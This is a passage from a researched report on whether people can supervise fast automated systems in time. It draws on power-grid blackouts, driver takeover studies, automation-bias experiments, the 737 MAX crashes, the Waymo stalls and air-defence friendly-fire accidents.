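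For three minutes after the Sammis-Star line tripped, the losses stayed fairly low. They sped up after 4:08:59, and the cascade was complete about three minutes later, with more than 508 generating units at 265 plants out of action. According to the Task Force, a cascade "cannot be stopped by human intervention once started." Its report also suggests that this limit on human intervention depended partly on equipment settings. Many of the lines had backup relays set to detect faults far beyond the line's own end. These relays tripped lines in response to overloads, which sped up the cascade and left operators less time to understand it.

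The cascade ended where the factor fell below one. Voltage and current swings weakened with distance, and regions with denser networks of high-voltage lines could absorb them. Most of New England separated from the failing area and kept its power. The relays had mostly operated as set, but nobody had coordinated their settings to limit a cascade.

### The Iberian blackout of April 28, 2025

The blackout that hit Spain and Portugal in 2025 spread through rising voltage. In an alternating-current grid, some energy, called reactive power, flows back and forth without doing useful work. Lightly loaded transmission lines produce reactive power and raise the local voltage, while equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage.

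*The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) describes how Spain's operators responded when power and voltage on the grid began to oscillate about half an hour before the collapse. They reconnected ten transmission lines, reduced exports to France and disconnected some reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. The oscillations died down, but the same steps raised the voltage, which was still within the permitted range.

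At 12:32 p.m. the voltage began to climb quickly. Large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts in 48 seconds. Spanish rules had them absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so they also absorbed less. The official investigation, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), by a panel that the European association of grid operators convened, gives the sequence that followed:

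| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |

Each plant that tripped to protect itself from high voltage stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage at other plants. The second large trip came 19 seconds after the first, and the third came about one second later. The last link to France, a direct-current line, stopped transmitting power at 12:33:24.

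Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that automatic load shedding then worked as designed, cutting off customers because the grid was short of generation. But this lightened the load on the remaining lines and removed equipment that absorbed reactive power, which raised the voltage further. Bialek adds that blocking the load shedding would not have saved the system.

Some plants had relays set to trip below the voltage that the rules required them to withstand, so each rise in voltage caused more trips than it otherwise would have. Several conventional power stations also absorbed less reactive power than they were supposed to. The Iberian blackout is therefore a less clear example of sound systems failing together than the case of the two booksellers.

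Manual voltage control was too slow to stop the blackout in the final 38 seconds, according to the panel's findings as cited in *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025). Only about 58 percent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and staff had to connect the rest by hand. In the ten minutes before those final seconds, they had time to act but much less warning than the operators in Ohio. Just before the first large trip, the main network near Granada was at 417.9 kilovolts, well below Spain's limit of 435. The relay that tripped was measuring voltage on equipment behind the connection to the main network, where operators generally do not monitor it.

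The better opportunity to prevent the blackout came long before that day. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (UK Energy Research Centre, 2026) notes that Spain's grid operator had already asked for renewable plants to help control voltage and was waiting for the regulator's approval. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of equipment able to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

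Some of that equipment would have been automatic too. A device that absorbs more reactive power as voltage rises counteracts the loop, and it can act in the seconds a person would need to read the screen. In France, about half the reactors can connect automatically if voltage rises quickly. In October 2025, six months after the blackout, Spain began authorising renewable plants to control voltage.

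## Can a person supervising a fast system stop it in time?

To stop a failing machine, a person has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do, act, and wait for the action to take effect. Time to corrective action covers all five steps. Spain's operators would have had to complete them all, including connecting reactors by hand, in the last 38 seconds before the Iberian blackout.

Much of the measured evidence comes from cars that drive themselves until they reach their limits and then ask the driver to take over. Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, tested 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a simulator, on a motorway at 120 kilometres an hour. Some steered throughout, some watched the automation, and others read or played Tetris on a tablet until a warning sounded. The times below are for the Tetris players.

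| What the driver did | Time by which 90 percent had done it |
|---|---|
| Looked at the road | 3–4 seconds |
| Had hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 seconds |
| Switched off the automation | 7–8 seconds |
| Glanced at the mirror and speedometer | 12–15 seconds |

Some drivers evidently took control before they had checked their surroundings or their speed. Automation explains only part of the delay in making these checks, because drivers who had been steering all along also needed time for them. The distracted drivers were up to five seconds slower. Some drivers did not take over within ten seconds, so the simulated car stopped by itself.

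Taking the wheel does not immediately restore steady control either. *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors* describes drivers who first had no control, then overshot, and only then steered steadily.

Averages make these handovers look easier than they are, and a system designed around the average leaves slower drivers too little time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites an average of 2.72 seconds from the warning to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. But averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and a minority of drivers typically took far longer than the rest. In *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the University of Southampton reports that 26 drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds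 to take over when nothing was urgent.

Some real cars give drivers much less time than the average. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* reports tests in which two cars met situations they could not handle and warned their drivers about half a second before drifting out of their lanes.

In all these experiments the car alerted the driver to the problem, and Kuehn and colleagues programmed theirs never to miss one. When a machine fails silently, the person has to notice the failure alone, which can take far longer than reacting to an alert. Knight's staff did not catch the problem in the hour and a half before the market opened, despite receiving 97 emails, and the operators at Three Mile Island took more than two hours to find the open valve.

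### Why good automation makes a poor rescuer

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why this problem can get worse as machines improve. Designers often automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they could not automate. Those parts usually include taking over when the system fails.

Bainbridge gave several reasons why the operator will be badly placed to do that. Manual skills fade without use, yet the operator has to take over when conditions are unusual and call for more skill than normal. People who control a process by hand also know its state and what it is likely to do next, whereas someone who has only been watching has to work this out during the emergency. She also cited research showing that even motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very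 little happens. Kuehn and colleagues mention similar early results from a follow-up study, in which drivers with nothing else to do could not stay alert during long automated drives.

Another of her ironies concerns speed. If a computer makes decisions because it can weigh more information faster than a person can, the person supervising it cannot check those decisions as they happen. The supervisor can only judge whether the results look plausible.

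Automation can make a plant safer even if its operators become worse at handling faults. Suppose a plant has one fault a week and its well-practised operators handle 99 percent of them. They fail to handle about one every two years. Now suppose better automation cuts the faults to one every five years, but the operators, who have hardly ever seen one, handle only half. They then fail once every ten years, so the plant is safer overall. But anyone who assumed that the operators would still handle 99 percent would expect one such failure every 500 years. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the largest investment in training.

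### Accepting the machine's answer

Supervisors who are alert and watching the right screen may still follow a machine's mistaken advice. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that pointed out events and recommended responses, while others had only the instruments. The instruments were always accurate, but the aid was occasionally wrong.

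The researchers looked for two kinds of mistake. An error of omission is a failure to respond to an event because the machine did not report it. When the aid missed an event, students who had the aid responded correctly about 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. An error of commission is following the machine's advice when better evidence contradicts it. Students did this in roughly two-thirds of the cases where the aid was wrong, although the correct reading was in front of them. The participants were not pilots, so the percentages may not carry over to a cockpit. But the comparison weakens the case for relying on a human backup, since the students with the aid did worse on the events it missed, which is when a backup is needed.

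*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether a partly or wholly obscured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, which the researchers made right or wrong at random. Participants could keep their first answer or switch.

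They switched about 23 percent of the time. With AI advice, the predicted rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 percent for people with somewhat more, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI and trust it without knowing its limits.

This interpretation is plausible, but switching is an imperfect measure of overreliance because it includes switches to correct advice as well as to wrong advice. The most knowledgeable people may also have rejected some correct advice. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, hardly better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to listen to a tested aid. The experiment is better evidence about who defers to AI than about how often a trained operator would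 miss its mistakes.

It also cannot isolate the effect of time pressure, since the harder rounds could combine less time with better-hidden aircraft. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2025) tested time pressure directly in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. They asked 28 trained pathologists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI system's estimate. The AI improved the pathologists' overall performance, but there was a 7 percent rate of automation bias, in which wrong advice led them to abandon a correct first judgement. Time pressure did not make this more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. With only 28 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on how often this happened.

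People sometimes overrule a machine under great pressure, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when a computer falsely reported American missiles. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, recounts a CNN report of a more recent case, in which American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because an analyst using AI had misidentified its cargo as parts for nuclear weapons. Someone found the error only when military planes were already in the air. Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias, but he also notes that the report does not explain how the analyst used the AI. The mistake could equally have been ordinary careless intelligence work.

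### The Boeing 737 MAX and the four-second pilot

Boeing's safety case for the 737 MAX depended on pilots reacting quickly to a fault in its flight-control software. The plane's larger engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added a function called MCAS to push it down. MCAS did this by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail. The plane had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but a high reading from one was enough to trigger MCAS. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

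*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a report by the NTSB, the American accident investigation agency, describes what happened when that sensor was wrong on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta on October 29, 2018. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds, the crew corrected it, and MCAS pushed again. It paused for almost two minutes while the crew had the wing flaps extended, then pushed more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew did not fully correct the last few, and all 189 people on board died.

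On March 10, 2019, the reading from the left angle-of-attack sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after takeoff. After MCAS pushed the nose down a second time, the crew discussed the switches that cut power to the stabilizer's motor and apparently used them. This was the right response, but the plane was still badly out of balance, and they had to keep pulling on the controls to hold it level. About half a minute before impact, they seem to have restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crash killed all 157 people on board, bringing the death toll from the two MCAS crashes to 346.

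Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted push and act on it immediately. Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds, according to the House Transportation Committee (2020), which investigated the plane's approval. But a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the condition "catastrophic", in test data that CBS News dates to 2012. Because Boeing counted on a timely response, it classified the hazard as "major", two levels below catastrophic, and this classification determined how strict the safety requirements would be.

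The simulator tests behind that classification were also incomplete, because Boeing's engineers reproduced the push but not the faulty sensor reading that would cause it. In flight, the same bad reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and produced alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews faced several apparent problems at once, with no tool to show them which to deal with first. The House committee adds that pilots were largely unaware that MCAS existed.

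The difference between four seconds and ten therefore explains only part of what went wrong. The Lion Air crew noticed the pushes and reversed them for minutes, but did not cut the power that drove them. The Ethiopian crew seem to have cut it, but the effect came too late or was too weak to make the plane easy to fly. Under a reaction-time standard that measures only the pilot's first movement, both crews would have counted as responding.

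On the flight before the Lion Air accident, a different crew met the same fault in the same aircraft, cut power to the stabilizer's motor, and flew on to land. Intervention was therefore possible, but only one of the three crews that faced this kind of fault survived, so the design could not rely on pilots to intervene successfully.

Boeing has acknowledged that its assumptions about pilot response time were wrong. The certification rules were also at fault. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* describes a draft Federal Aviation Administration review that found Boeing had met every certification requirement, but implied that both organisations' assumptions about reaction time were faulty.

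### When hundreds of machines ask at once

Each 737 MAX crew had one machine to deal with, but a fleet can overwhelm its supervisors even when each vehicle drives cautiously. This happened during a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. Waymo's driverless taxis there are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and they wait until someone answers.

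Traffic lights began to fail around noon, but Waymo's cars had no notable trouble for several hours. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that at about 5 p.m. the cars began sending far more requests than normal and the answers slowed. Cars waited at intersections that were already congested. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

News reports often said that about 1,500 cars stalled, and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, puts the number at more than 1,500. But Waymo's filing lists only 829 cars operating in the affected area. The filing counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, so many cars must have stopped more than once. Waymo says some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The remainder is consistent with the authority's count of at least 63 cars that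 people had to retrieve.

SFCTA reports that at least three cars hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. Some cars also blocked each other, and Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. That is difficult for remote workers who handle each car separately.

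A backlog can grow quickly once requests arrive faster than staff can handle them. If ten workers each need 30 seconds per request, together they can answer 20 a minute. They keep up with 15 requests a minute, but at 30 the backlog grows by ten every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait another 15 minutes. Waymo's representatives declined to tell the city's supervisors the ratio of remote workers to cars, so its actual staffing is unknown.

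The company could probably staff for ordinary days because its cars usually need help at different times. During the power cut, they needed it at the same time. Spare servers that share one faulty update have the same problem, except that here the shared resource was human attention. Having a human in the loop did prevent cars from driving into intersections without confirmation, but it left them standing in the road.

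### What improves the odds

Some measures help people intervene, and the simplest is to keep them watching. In the simulator study, 90 percent of the drivers who were monitoring the automation had their hands on the wheel within about 2.5 seconds, compared with six or seven seconds for the Tetris players. But the drives lasted only about five minutes, so they hardly tested Bainbridge's point about attention.

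Earlier warnings also help, up to a point. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites an experiment in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds of warning but most safely with seven. Liang and colleagues found that the warning times recommended in various studies were on average six seconds longer than drivers' takeover time of 2.65 seconds. Drivers need the extra time to carry out the manoeuvre, but if the warning comes much too early, they may take it for a false alarm.

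Training can make people check the machine more. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people manage a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Both results suggest that overreliance is partly a habit that employers can change.

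The design of the screen matters too. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), tested ways of presenting AI advice on 199 people. Making them decide first, wait for the advice, or ask for it reduced overreliance more than showing the advice with an explanation. But participants rated the most effective designs lowest, and all three take extra time, so they suit a doctor reading a scan better than an operator with ten seconds. For cockpits, the NTSB recommended displays that direct pilots to the most urgent action when several alerts come on together, which would shorten the step at which the Lion Air crew got stuck.

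An operator who trusts a system too little can also cause an accident by rejecting good advice. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that people often trust a new technology too much at first and then too little as it improves. The aim is for trust to match how reliable the machine is in the situation at hand.

Another approach is to ask people fewer questions. Waymo now has an alert for sudden surges in requests about dead traffic lights, and it can mark a whole region as blacked out so that its cars need less confirmation. Replacing many human judgements with one should shorten the queue, but a mistake in that judgement would give every car in the region wrong information.

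### A test for real supervision

For a single decision, supervision is real if

time available ≥ time to notice + understand + decide + act + take effect.

*Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* applies a version of this test to cars. The time available is the distance to the hazard minus a safety margin, divided by the car's speed. At 120 kilometres an hour, with an obstacle 300 metres ahead and a margin of 60 metres, that is 7.2 seconds. Kuehn and colleagues recommend more than eight seconds for at least 90 percent of drivers to react correctly, so this handover fails the test and the car has to protect itself, for instance by braking. The time a person needs to respond should be based on slow people on a bad day, with all the alarms that would accompany a real fault, whereas Boeing used an optimistic time and left out the alarms.

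When decisions keep arriving, the time a request spends waiting for attention belongs on the right-hand side as well. The supervisors will fall behind for as long as

decisions per minute × minutes per decision > number of supervisors.

Supervisors need spare time even below that limit. In a standard queueing model with one supervisor and requests arriving at random, a request waits on average as long as one decision takes if the supervisor is busy half the time, and nine times as long if the supervisor is busy 90 percent of the time. An average taken over quiet weeks is a poor guide to an hour in which every machine needs help for the same reason.

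The bank in the earlier example, whose 20 programs approve 1,200 payments a minute, would need 600 reviewers if each payment took 30 seconds to check. With ten reviewers, each payment would get half a second, so a human would formally be in the loop but could not really review anything. The bank could instead have the reviewers watch total losses and stop the programs if something looked wrong. A fault that lost $600 a minute and took ten minutes to stop would cost $6,000, which most banks could accept. Officers who approve proposed targets, or the crew of a Patriot air-defence battery, cannot rely on watching totals, because the first wrong action may already have killed someone.

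## What have air-defence accidents shown?

Militaries automated air defence before most other kinds of combat because an incoming missile leaves crews little time to respond. If a missile skims the sea at 300 metres a second and a ship's radar first detects it 24 kilometres away, it will arrive in 80 seconds. The crew has to identify it, choose a weapon and fire early enough to hit it at a safe distance. If ten such missiles arrive together and the crew deals with them one at a time, it has eight seconds for each.

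Hawley (2017) argues in *Patriot Wars* that intercepting a ballistic missile involves too many steps, in too little time, for a person to take part in each one. He draws on more than 35 years as a psychologist working with the American Patriot system.

### How much control the crew has

Patriot is a ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and short-range ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement (a human "in the loop"). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (a human "on the loop"). Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

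Aegis, the combat system on many American warships, tracks and classifies aircraft and missiles and matches weapons to them. It can also automate the firing sequence, or the crew can keep the decision to fire. Phalanx, a fast-firing gun with its own radar, is a ship's last defence against missiles. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) notes that both systems can select and engage targets under defined conditions without a person firing each shot. Scharre, in *Autonomous Weapons and the Future of War*, counts at least 30 countries with defensive weapons that work this way under human supervision.

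Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many aircraft and mistakes are more likely. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance was to leave the automatic mode off, but crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley urged caution in a 1992 paper, but the Army kept relying on the mode and reduced its crews' training and experience.

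### The British Tornado

On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry's findings.

The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

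The computer classified objects partly by how they flew. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

An encrypted IFF reply would have prevented the shootdown, but the Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not show. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but this battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

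The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. American investigators found no negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

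The IFF check was weaker protection than it seemed. The computer already counted the lack of a reply as a sign of a hostile missile, so the crew learned little new from seeing that there was none.

### A false missile and a real F/A-18

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the jet's pilot fired a missile at the battery. Nobody was hurt. By then, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Hawley writes that they kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the computer could choose a target but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

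In early April, radar interference caused the Patriot system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software and military accidents, explains that when Patriot radars close to each other followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks". The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but in automatic mode the first available launcher fired.

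This type of interceptor uses its own seeker to find the target as it gets close. There was no missile, and the interceptor hit a nearby US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

The standby arrangement was unusual because the human order that prepared the launchers also approved whatever the computer had already selected. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not stopped the missile after launch. Hawley considers that unfair, since the evidence looked much clearer afterwards than it had at the time.

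### Why most alarms can be false

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot crews faced nine ballistic missiles in the 2003 Iraq war, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. When real targets are this rare, even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms.

Suppose a classifier recognises 99 percent of missiles and mistakes only one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile. Over the whole war it would flag about nine missiles and 41 friendly flights, so 82 percent of its alarms would be false. The general rule is

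chance that an alarm is real = (missiles × detection rate) ÷ (missiles × detection rate + friendly flights × false-alarm rate).

To bring false alarms down to the number of true ones, the classifier could mistake only about one flight in 4,600.

Patriot did much better than this imaginary classifier, with two wrongful shootdowns in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. The rate per observation was lower still, because about 60 batteries could each observe the same aircraft repeatedly, and the Board estimated that there were millions of possible observations. Yet Patriot fired only 11 times at what it had classified as a missile, and two of those firings (18 percent) each shot down a friendly aircraft.

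The same imaginary classifier would work well in a heavy attack. With 200 missiles and 200 friendly flights, it would give 198 true alarms and, on average, 0.2 false ones. The Board made a similar point about Patriot, whose largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but were a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. A crew deciding whether to believe an alarm needs to know what else is flying. The Board wrote that a Patriot battery "can be very much alone," and many batteries lacked this information.

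A second check helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. If it dismissed 99 percent of the 41 false alarms and never dismissed a real missile, an average of about 0.4 false alarms would remain, and about 96 percent of the remaining alarms would be real. The encrypted IFF system should have been such a check, but the Board found that it performed very poorly. Exercises had already exposed the problem, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

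### USS Vincennes: correct data, wrong belief

Fifteen years before the Patriot crews accepted a wrong classification from the computer, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes had accurate data but came to believe the opposite of what the data showed. On July 3, 1988, the ship fired two missiles at Iran Air flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The Vincennes was in Iranian waters, investigating reports that speedboats were attacking merchant ships.

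The Aegis system recorded the airliner climbing, as a passenger plane would after takeoff. The crew reported that it was descending towards them and mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. According to *Machine Failing*, the decision to fire came only four minutes after the plane appeared on radar.

The Navy and Congress largely blamed human error under stress. They thought the crew had expected an attack and unconsciously misread information that did not fit that expectation. Later studies put more emphasis on the displays. Aegis showed the plane's altitude but not how fast it was changing, so operators had to compare readings from different moments in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, had argued unsuccessfully for a rate-of-change indicator in the 1970s. Some operators may also have mistaken the shrinking distance to the plane for a falling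 altitude.

Another possibility is that the crew received data about the wrong aircraft. Aegis gives each aircraft a track number. According to one reconstruction, it automatically changed the airliner's number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy plane landing on a carrier. Crew members who looked up the old number would have received correct data about a plane that was descending. This would explain why several people made the same mistake, but it is uncertain whether it happened. If it did, the computer should have alerted the crew to the change.

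The available evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right, and more than one may be. In all of them, the crew had to interpret a lot of information in a few minutes, using displays that made an important fact hard to see. A person, not the computer, made the decision to fire. The speed of the encounter caused harm by affecting how people understood the situation.

### The South African anti-aircraft gun

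In October 2007, a 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun fired out of control during an exercise at Lohatla, South Africa, killing nine soldiers and wounding more than a dozen. Early press reports suggested a software fault, because a computer could aim the gun. The South African military later blamed a mechanical failure, but people still disagree about the cause.

The accident is therefore weak evidence about the dangers of software. It is stronger evidence about the dangers of speed, since guns of this type fire more than a dozen rounds a second. A soldier in the line of fire would have no time to move, whether the fault was mechanical or in the software.

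### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The American cruiser USS Gettysburg also carried Aegis when it fired at friendly aircraft in the Red Sea on December 22, 2024. The carrier group it was protecting had just struck the Houthis in Yemen, who responded with drones and missiles sooner than the crew expected. The crew then mistook two F/A-18s returning to the carrier for anti-ship missiles and fired at them.

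Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts the Navy's investigation of a cruiser that fired missiles at two jets. The first missile hit its target, and both crew members ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The cruiser had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

Link 16, the datalink that shares the positions of friendly ships and aircraft, had failed for about three hours that evening. The ship's IFF system had been unreliable for weeks. The people on watch did not know it wasn't working, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. They also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. As with the Tornado, an equipment problem meant that a friendly signal was missing, which made the aircraft look hostile.

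After someone on the carrier reported the first engagement, the watch officer there took almost five minutes to give the order to hold fire. The cruiser had launched both missiles within about a minute of each other. A much faster order might have prevented the second shot, but it would have come too late for the first jet.

The investigators put most of the blame on the captain, whose decision they called "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense. They also criticised the crew for relying too much on information from the ship's technology. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a crew that did not challenge mistakes forcefully enough. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the ships it was defending.

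Navy officials told reporters that the IFF software problem existed across the fleet, so the accident cannot be explained only as one crew's failure. It was a common-mode failure, in which many ships shared the same fault. Better training might have led the captain to hold fire, but the same faulty picture could still have misled other crews. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

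Friendly fire brought down more American jets in 2026, but the official accounts give too little detail to show what part automation played. CENTCOM reported in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three F-15Es during the war with Iran, and that all six aircrew survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who suspect a fighter jet, rather than the ground-based system that CENTCOM's wording suggests. In September, Valduga (2026) reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that congressional researchers had also listed the three losses as friendly fire.

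On December 4 an American F-16 pilot ejected over the Strait of Hormuz. The military has preliminarily attributed the crash to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). A full investigation is under way.

### What slower fire would have cost

Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending in 2003. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths. The count is fairly convincing because other sensors observed the eight successes. However, these missiles were slower than some and did not break up in flight as the Scuds of 1991 had.

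Claims about Patriot's earlier performance should be treated with more caution. After the 1991 war, the Army first said that Patriot had intercepted 45 of 47 Scuds. It later cut its estimate to 79 percent over Saudi Arabia and 40 percent over Israel, and Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003) cites a congressional audit that put the figure at 9 percent. The dispute was still going in 1999, when *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues) reviewed the technical arguments.

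People can also die when an air-defence system fails to intercept a missile. In 1991 a Scud hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A timing error had built up in a Patriot computer while it ran for a long time without a restart, so the system lost track of the missile. Technicians knew of the problem and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer that long without restarting it.

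A rough calculation shows when delaying fire for an extra check might have saved lives in 2003. Suppose the check would have prevented both Patriot shootdowns, which killed three people, but the delay would have let some of the nine missiles through. If each of those had killed 28 people, as at Dhahran, the check would have increased total deaths if it let through more than about one missile in 84. But the Dhahran strike was exceptionally deadly. If each had killed one person on average, the check would have reduced total deaths as long as it let through fewer than one in three.

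After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force slowed the launch procedure by requiring Patriot crews to get specific authorisation before every launch. Hawley says that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this. No more ballistic missiles came during the war, so we don't know how much the rule would have weakened the defence against them.

Several other precautions might have saved the Tornado without slowing the battery crew's response to a real missile. Engineers could have narrowed the criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, staff could have loaded the missing IFF code, and planners could have routed returning aircraft away from the batteries.

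### Machine, crew and time

The false track that led to the F/A-18 shootdown is the clearest machine failure, because no missile was there. The Tornado's misclassification is less clear, because the computer applied its criteria as programmed, but the criteria were wrong for Iraq. *Machine Failing* puts much of the responsibility for the Patriot and Aegis failures on the way the military bought software, consulting operators too late to change the design. That seems right for the poor altitude display and the known IFF problems, but less so for the ghost tracks, which would have been hard to discover during development.

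Crews also made errors, above all in reporting a climbing airliner as descending and in firing from the Gettysburg without reliably knowing where their own jets were. The order to ready the launchers was another mistake, but the batteries' settings made it easy to make. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, because the crew can't judge when to overrule it. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis and finds that differences in doctrine and training can lead organisations to use similar technology very differently. The Gettysburg accident suggests that a good training system helps only if the crew on watch has received the training.

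Time mattered most in the Tornado case, where waiting would probably have saved the plane. Even there, part of the pressure came from a doctrine of firing early, which left the firing crew less than the full minute they had to decide. A display that showed the plane climbing would have let the Vincennes crew make better use of their four minutes. On the Gettysburg, the equipment had been failing for weeks before anyone fired, so a working datalink would probably have helped the captain more than another minute to think.

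## What have false alarms of nuclear attack shown?

A Patriot crew may have a minute to judge a radar track. Officers who watch for nuclear missiles usually have longer, but a wrong decision could start a war that kills millions. Four false alarms between 1979 and 1995 show how people and machines have performed under these conditions. None led to a launch, and experts still disagree about how close each one came.

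### Half an hour at most

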